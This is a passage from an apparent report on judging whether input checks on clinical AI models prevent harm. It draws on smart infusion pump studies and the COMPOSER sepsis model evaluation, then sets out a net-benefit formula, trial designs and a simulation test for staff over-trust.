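The closest parallel in long use is the smart infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. The pump compares the programmed dose with limits in a drug library, which each hospital sets up for its own drugs and wards. The limits are soft or hard, as on drug orders. A hard limit blocks the infusion until the nurse reprograms the pump, according to Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020) in *Making Healthcare Safer III*. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from Bogotá, where the hard limit for midazolam, a sedative, was 15 mg an hour and the pumps blocked an attempt to give 200 mg an hour.

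In a 2005 controlled trial of smart pumps, Rothschild and colleagues found no measurable fall in serious medication errors, and gave staff bypassing the limits as a likely reason. In *Beneficios y riesgos en el uso de bombas de infusión inteligentes*, written for the Spanish health ministry, Sánchez Piedra, Roncal Redín and Martín Sánchez (2026) summarise a 2014 review of 22 studies. Only one of those studies was a randomised trial, and it appears to be Rothschild's. They report that it also found no significant fall in preventable injuries from drugs.

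Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observed 2,008 infusions at 16 hospital trusts in England. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions on smart pumps and 10.8% of those on other pumps. The drug library had no suitable entry for a third of the infusions on smart pumps, and nurses sometimes skipped the library when it did have one, so they used it for only 356 of 640 infusions (56%). The error rate was not significantly lower even when they used the library.

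Many of the errors were ones that a dose limit cannot catch. In 75 cases the patient was receiving an infusion that nobody had prescribed, often a harmless fluid to flush the line. The protocol for the English study, *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, cites earlier observations by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 delivering the wrong drug. They estimated that smart pumps working alone would have prevented one of these errors.

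A study of this size could still miss the pumps' main benefit, stopping rare, extreme overdoses. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in newborns and infants. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts to exceed the maximum, or about one in every 2,300 starts. Some of these attempts were at 7 to 29 times the permitted dose. At the same rate, the 1,202 English infusions on ordinary pumps would include about 0.5 such errors, so the English comparison provides almost no evidence about them.

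### When fewer catches count as success

Counts of blocked doses are a poor substitute for outcomes. The Bogotá pumps recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks in a year, but the attempted doses of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, ranged from 0.9 to 280 micrograms per kilogram per minute against a limit of 0.8. An attempt at 280 was surely a mistake, but an attempt at 0.9 may have been a doctor's deliberate choice for a very sick patient, which would make the block a false alarm. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues also write that the system prevented 76% of potential adverse events from excessive doses, but in their results 76% is the share of blocks on high-risk drugs that involved midazolam, fentanyl or noradrenaline.

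Van Horn and colleagues, whose study the Spanish review describes, looked at two children's hospitals in Kentucky that had linked their pumps to electronic prescriptions, so that the order itself filled in the dose. "Harm averted" events fell from 1,731 to 295 in comparable six-month periods. Nurses probably typed fewer wrong doses, but the count would also have fallen if the pumps had become worse at catching them. If an AI input check's flags drop by half, a hospital likewise needs an independent estimate of the error rate to tell whether there are fewer errors or the check is missing more of them.

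Incident reports are also hard to interpret. At a mother-and-child hospital studied by Guerin and colleagues, reports about infusions rose from 1,432 to 1,834 in the first year with smart pumps, then fell to 1,389 in the second. Staff may have made more mistakes with unfamiliar equipment, or reported a larger share of them.

Some studies did find improvements. One before-and-after study in the 2014 review found 22% fewer adverse drug events, which it detected with software that searched records for signs of them. Hall and colleagues describe an Australian hospital that introduced smart pumps and then saw its error rate fall from 8.1% to 3.9%. The rate had already fallen from 16.6% when pharmacists began annotating medication charts, so part of the second fall may have been a continuation of the first.

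Newer research mostly concerns infusion pumps linked to health records. Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability*, found three studies, and in all three there were fewer administration errors after the pumps were linked. None of the studies measured adverse drug events. The reviewers work for BD, which makes infusion pumps. Sánchez Piedra and colleagues found that the recent studies compared results before and after a change, without a concurrent control group, and seldom measured what happened to patients.

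NVKF's *Leidraad Infusietechnologie* (July 2026), a Dutch guideline, advises hospitals only to consider pumps with drug libraries, and only if they can meet the conditions for using them safely. Richtlijnendatabase's *Table 2. Characteristics of included studies* (2026) lists the five studies behind this advice, all rated at high risk of bias.

The pump studies give better guidance on how to run a check than on how much harm it prevents. The first thing to measure is how many inputs the check tests. AHRQ PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024) describes a children's hospital where staff used the pumps' dose checks for only 46% of infusions. Updating the drug library there did more than any other change to increase use and reduce alerts. A check on an AI model's inputs could also lose coverage, for example if nobody writes rules for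 a new laboratory test.

### Fewer deaths from sepsis in San Diego

The evidence for COMPOSER, the sepsis model that abstains on unfamiliar cases, is of the kind in the bottom row of the table. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego. Of these, 5,065 came in the 23 months before COMPOSER went live in December 2022, and 1,152 came in the five months after. When the model predicted sepsis, nurses saw an alert as they opened the patient's record.

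The team used past trends, the season and the mix of patients to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER:

| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | With COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full treatment bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

Use of the treatment bundle, which includes blood tests, fluids and prompt antibiotics, rose by 5.0 percentage points more than expected. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths. The small difference in intensive care was not statistically significant.

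More than half of the fall in deaths depends on a statistical model's estimate of what the death rate would have been without COMPOSER. Compared with the actual earlier rate, the death rate was only 0.8 percentage points lower, or about nine patients. Some adjustment is reasonable, because COMPOSER's five months ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the estimate can't be checked directly, because COMPOSER was in use that winter.

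Other changes could explain part of the result. The hospitals spent about six months preparing, surveyed and trained the nurses, and gave them regular feedback once the alerts started. Staff who had just been trained to look for sepsis might have treated it faster even without the software. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024) adds that people may have worked differently because they knew they were being observed. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Both used COMPOSER, so there was no comparison group over the same months.

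The alert may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. To enter the study, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert could prompt both. From the published totals, there were 7.2 sepsis patients a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 a day with it. If the extra patients were milder cases, the death rate would fall even if nobody received better care. Winter infections could also explain the rise. Patients' illness scores at the onset of sepsis were much the same in both periods, which is evidence against a shift to milder cases but does not rule it out.

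Boussina and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. In response to just over half of the alerts, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But nurses would call a doctor first for patients who looked very ill, and doctors would treat such patients quickly anyway.

Even if COMPOSER caused the whole improvement, the study could not show how much its input check contributed. The prediction model, the check, the alert and the training campaign formed one package, and Kwong and colleagues credit the package as a whole. The main article does not include the number of live cases the check rejected or those patients' outcomes. The check may have helped by keeping false alarms low enough for nurses to take the alerts seriously, since they left only 5.9% unanswered, but a good alert with no input check might have done as well.

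Boussina and colleagues cite a small randomised trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, which found fewer deaths and shorter stays among 142 patients when hospital staff used a sepsis algorithm. The trial is stronger evidence that sepsis alerts can help, but it also tested a prediction algorithm rather than a check on the algorithm's inputs.

### What a true flag must be worth

In the San Diego study, nobody measured the effect on patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. A hospital that wants to know whether a check is worthwhile has to count both sides:

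benefit = N × [p × Se × a × h − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × c]

N is the number of inputs and p the share that are wrong. Se and Sp are the check's sensitivity and specificity. Staff act on a share a of true flags, averting an average harm h each time, and each false alarm causes an average harm c. Both h and c must be in the same unit, such as money or days of illness.

In the earlier example of 100,000 samples, the check raised 80 true flags and 3,996 false ones. If staff act on every true flag, the net benefit is 80 × h − 3,996 × c, which is positive only if h is more than about 50 times c. If one false alarm in 50 did as much harm as correcting one error prevents, the check would have no net benefit. The next table gives the break-even ratio of h to c for the same sensitivity and specificity.

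| Share of inputs that are wrong | Staff act on all true flags | Staff act on half | Staff act on a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 0.8% | 6 | 12 | 31 |
| 2% | 2.5 | 5 | 12 |

If each false alarm takes a technician five minutes, 50 of them take a little over four hours. Preventing one transfusion reaction or one missed cancer would easily justify that time, but h is an average over all the corrected errors, most of which might have done no harm. If only one mislabelled tube in 50 would have led to a serious injury, technicians have to handle about 2,500 false alarms for each injury the check prevents. That takes about 208 hours, which many hospitals would still accept.

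The answer changes if a false alarm delays treatment. A false alarm can take five minutes of a technician's time, but it can also make a patient with a truly dangerous potassium level wait an hour. An average that counts only the technician's time would make the check look much better than it is. The hospital should also subtract the cost of building and maintaining the check, which the formula leaves out.

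A hospital can use the formula without exact values by trying a low and a high estimate of h and checking whether the benefit stays positive. If it does, the decision is easy. Otherwise, the hospital can use the formula to find which number to measure first. For most input checks, that number will be h, because very few studies have followed corrected errors far enough to learn what effect they would have had.

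### The same model with and without the check

A direct trial would run the same AI model in two groups and act on the input check's flags in only one. The software would test every input and record the flags in both groups, but in the control group nobody would see them and the model would use the values as they arrived. Everything else, including training and alerts, would be the same, so the trial would isolate the effect of the check, which the San Diego study could not do.

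One way to find out whether the check reduces harm is to randomise each flagged input. When a potassium of 6.8 fails the check, the software decides at random whether to hold it or let it through. This is efficient because the trial leaves out the great majority of inputs, which pass the check and would be treated the same in both groups. Even so, harm is so rare that the trial would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of flagged inputs are real errors, one real error in 20 would hurt the patient, and the check prevents half of that harm. The share of flagged inputs that lead to harm would then fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. To detect that difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the trial would need about 94,000 flagged inputs. A laboratory that runs the check from the example on 2,000 samples a day would flag about 82 of them, so the trial would take more than three years.

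If the trial instead counted wrong inputs that reached the model, and the check cut these from 2% to 1% of flagged inputs, about 4,600 flagged inputs would be enough, and the same laboratory could finish in eight weeks. This difference in length helps explain why so few studies measure harm. A sensible compromise is to run the short trial first, measure how often the wrong inputs change a decision, and keep the long trial for checks that pass the short one.

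Hiding flags raises an ethical problem, because researchers should not let an impossible value, such as a potassium of 41, into a live model. The trial can keep hard limits on impossible values in both groups and randomise only whether the doubtful flags are shown. An independent monitor could also see the hidden flags and intervene when an error looked dangerous, though each intervention would make the check appear less useful than it is.

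Randomising single inputs also cannot measure how the check changes people's habits, because the same staff handle both groups. To measure that, the hospital has to randomise whole wards. Patients on the same ward share nurses and routines, so their results tend to be similar and each extra patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar results are within a ward. With 200 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

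If a hospital cannot run a full trial, it can introduce the check on different wards at randomly chosen dates. The wards still waiting for the check serve as a comparison group until the last ward gets it. Sánchez Piedra and colleagues call for stronger studies of this kind for infusion pumps, with concurrent control groups and trials under everyday conditions.

Whatever the design, researchers must look equally hard for errors in both groups. If staff investigate only the flags they can see, the group with the check will appear to have more wrong inputs, just as Guerin's hospital had more incident reports in its first year. Retesting a random sample of inputs from both groups avoids this and also finds errors the check missed. A check that prevents ten wrong alerts but delays 500 correct ones could pass a trial that counts only wrong alerts, so the trial should also record how long each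 result took to reach the ward, how often the model gave no score, and how many patients had a second blood draw.

### Trusting what the check lets through

People who know that software has tested an input may look at it less carefully themselves. Sánchez Piedra and colleagues warn that blind trust in automation can make staff less vigilant and lead them to overlook problems. Pablo Garcia's nurse similarly relied on the barcode scanner to check whether 39 tablets could be right.

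The infusion studies show little sign of a large effect. If smart pumps had made English nurses careless, one might expect more errors on those pumps than on ordinary ones, but there were not. Staff in Bogotá bypassed the drug library in a third of infusions, and staff in the neonatal study overrode 79% of soft alerts, which hardly suggests blind trust. But these figures are weak evidence because overrides measure how people respond to warnings, and over-trust causes harm when people take the absence of a warning as approval.

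Simple arithmetic shows when this would matter most. Suppose staff without a check notice 30 of every 100 wrong inputs. With a check, they correct every error it flags, and they either stay as alert as before or stop looking for other errors.

| Check's sensitivity | Errors caught if staff stay alert | Errors caught if staff stop looking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 10 |
| 40% | 58 | 40 |
| 80% | 86 | 80 |

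If everyone relied completely on a check that finds 80% of errors, it would still be a large improvement, but a check that finds 10%, like the potassium check in Calgary, would leave patients worse off than no check at all. The loss from relying on a check would probably be smaller in practice, because few people stop looking entirely and errors that pass a check tend to be hard for people to notice too.

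A hospital can measure the effect in a simulation. Researchers would give staff realistic records with planted errors that the check is known to miss, such as a weight entered in pounds that passes the range rule. Half the staff would see that the check had passed the record, and the other half would see no mention of a check. If the first group found fewer of the errors, the difference would measure over-trust. The same test could compare messages. A green tick beside a weight invites more confidence than "within 30–250 kg; no earlier weight to compare", which shows the nurse what has not been checked.
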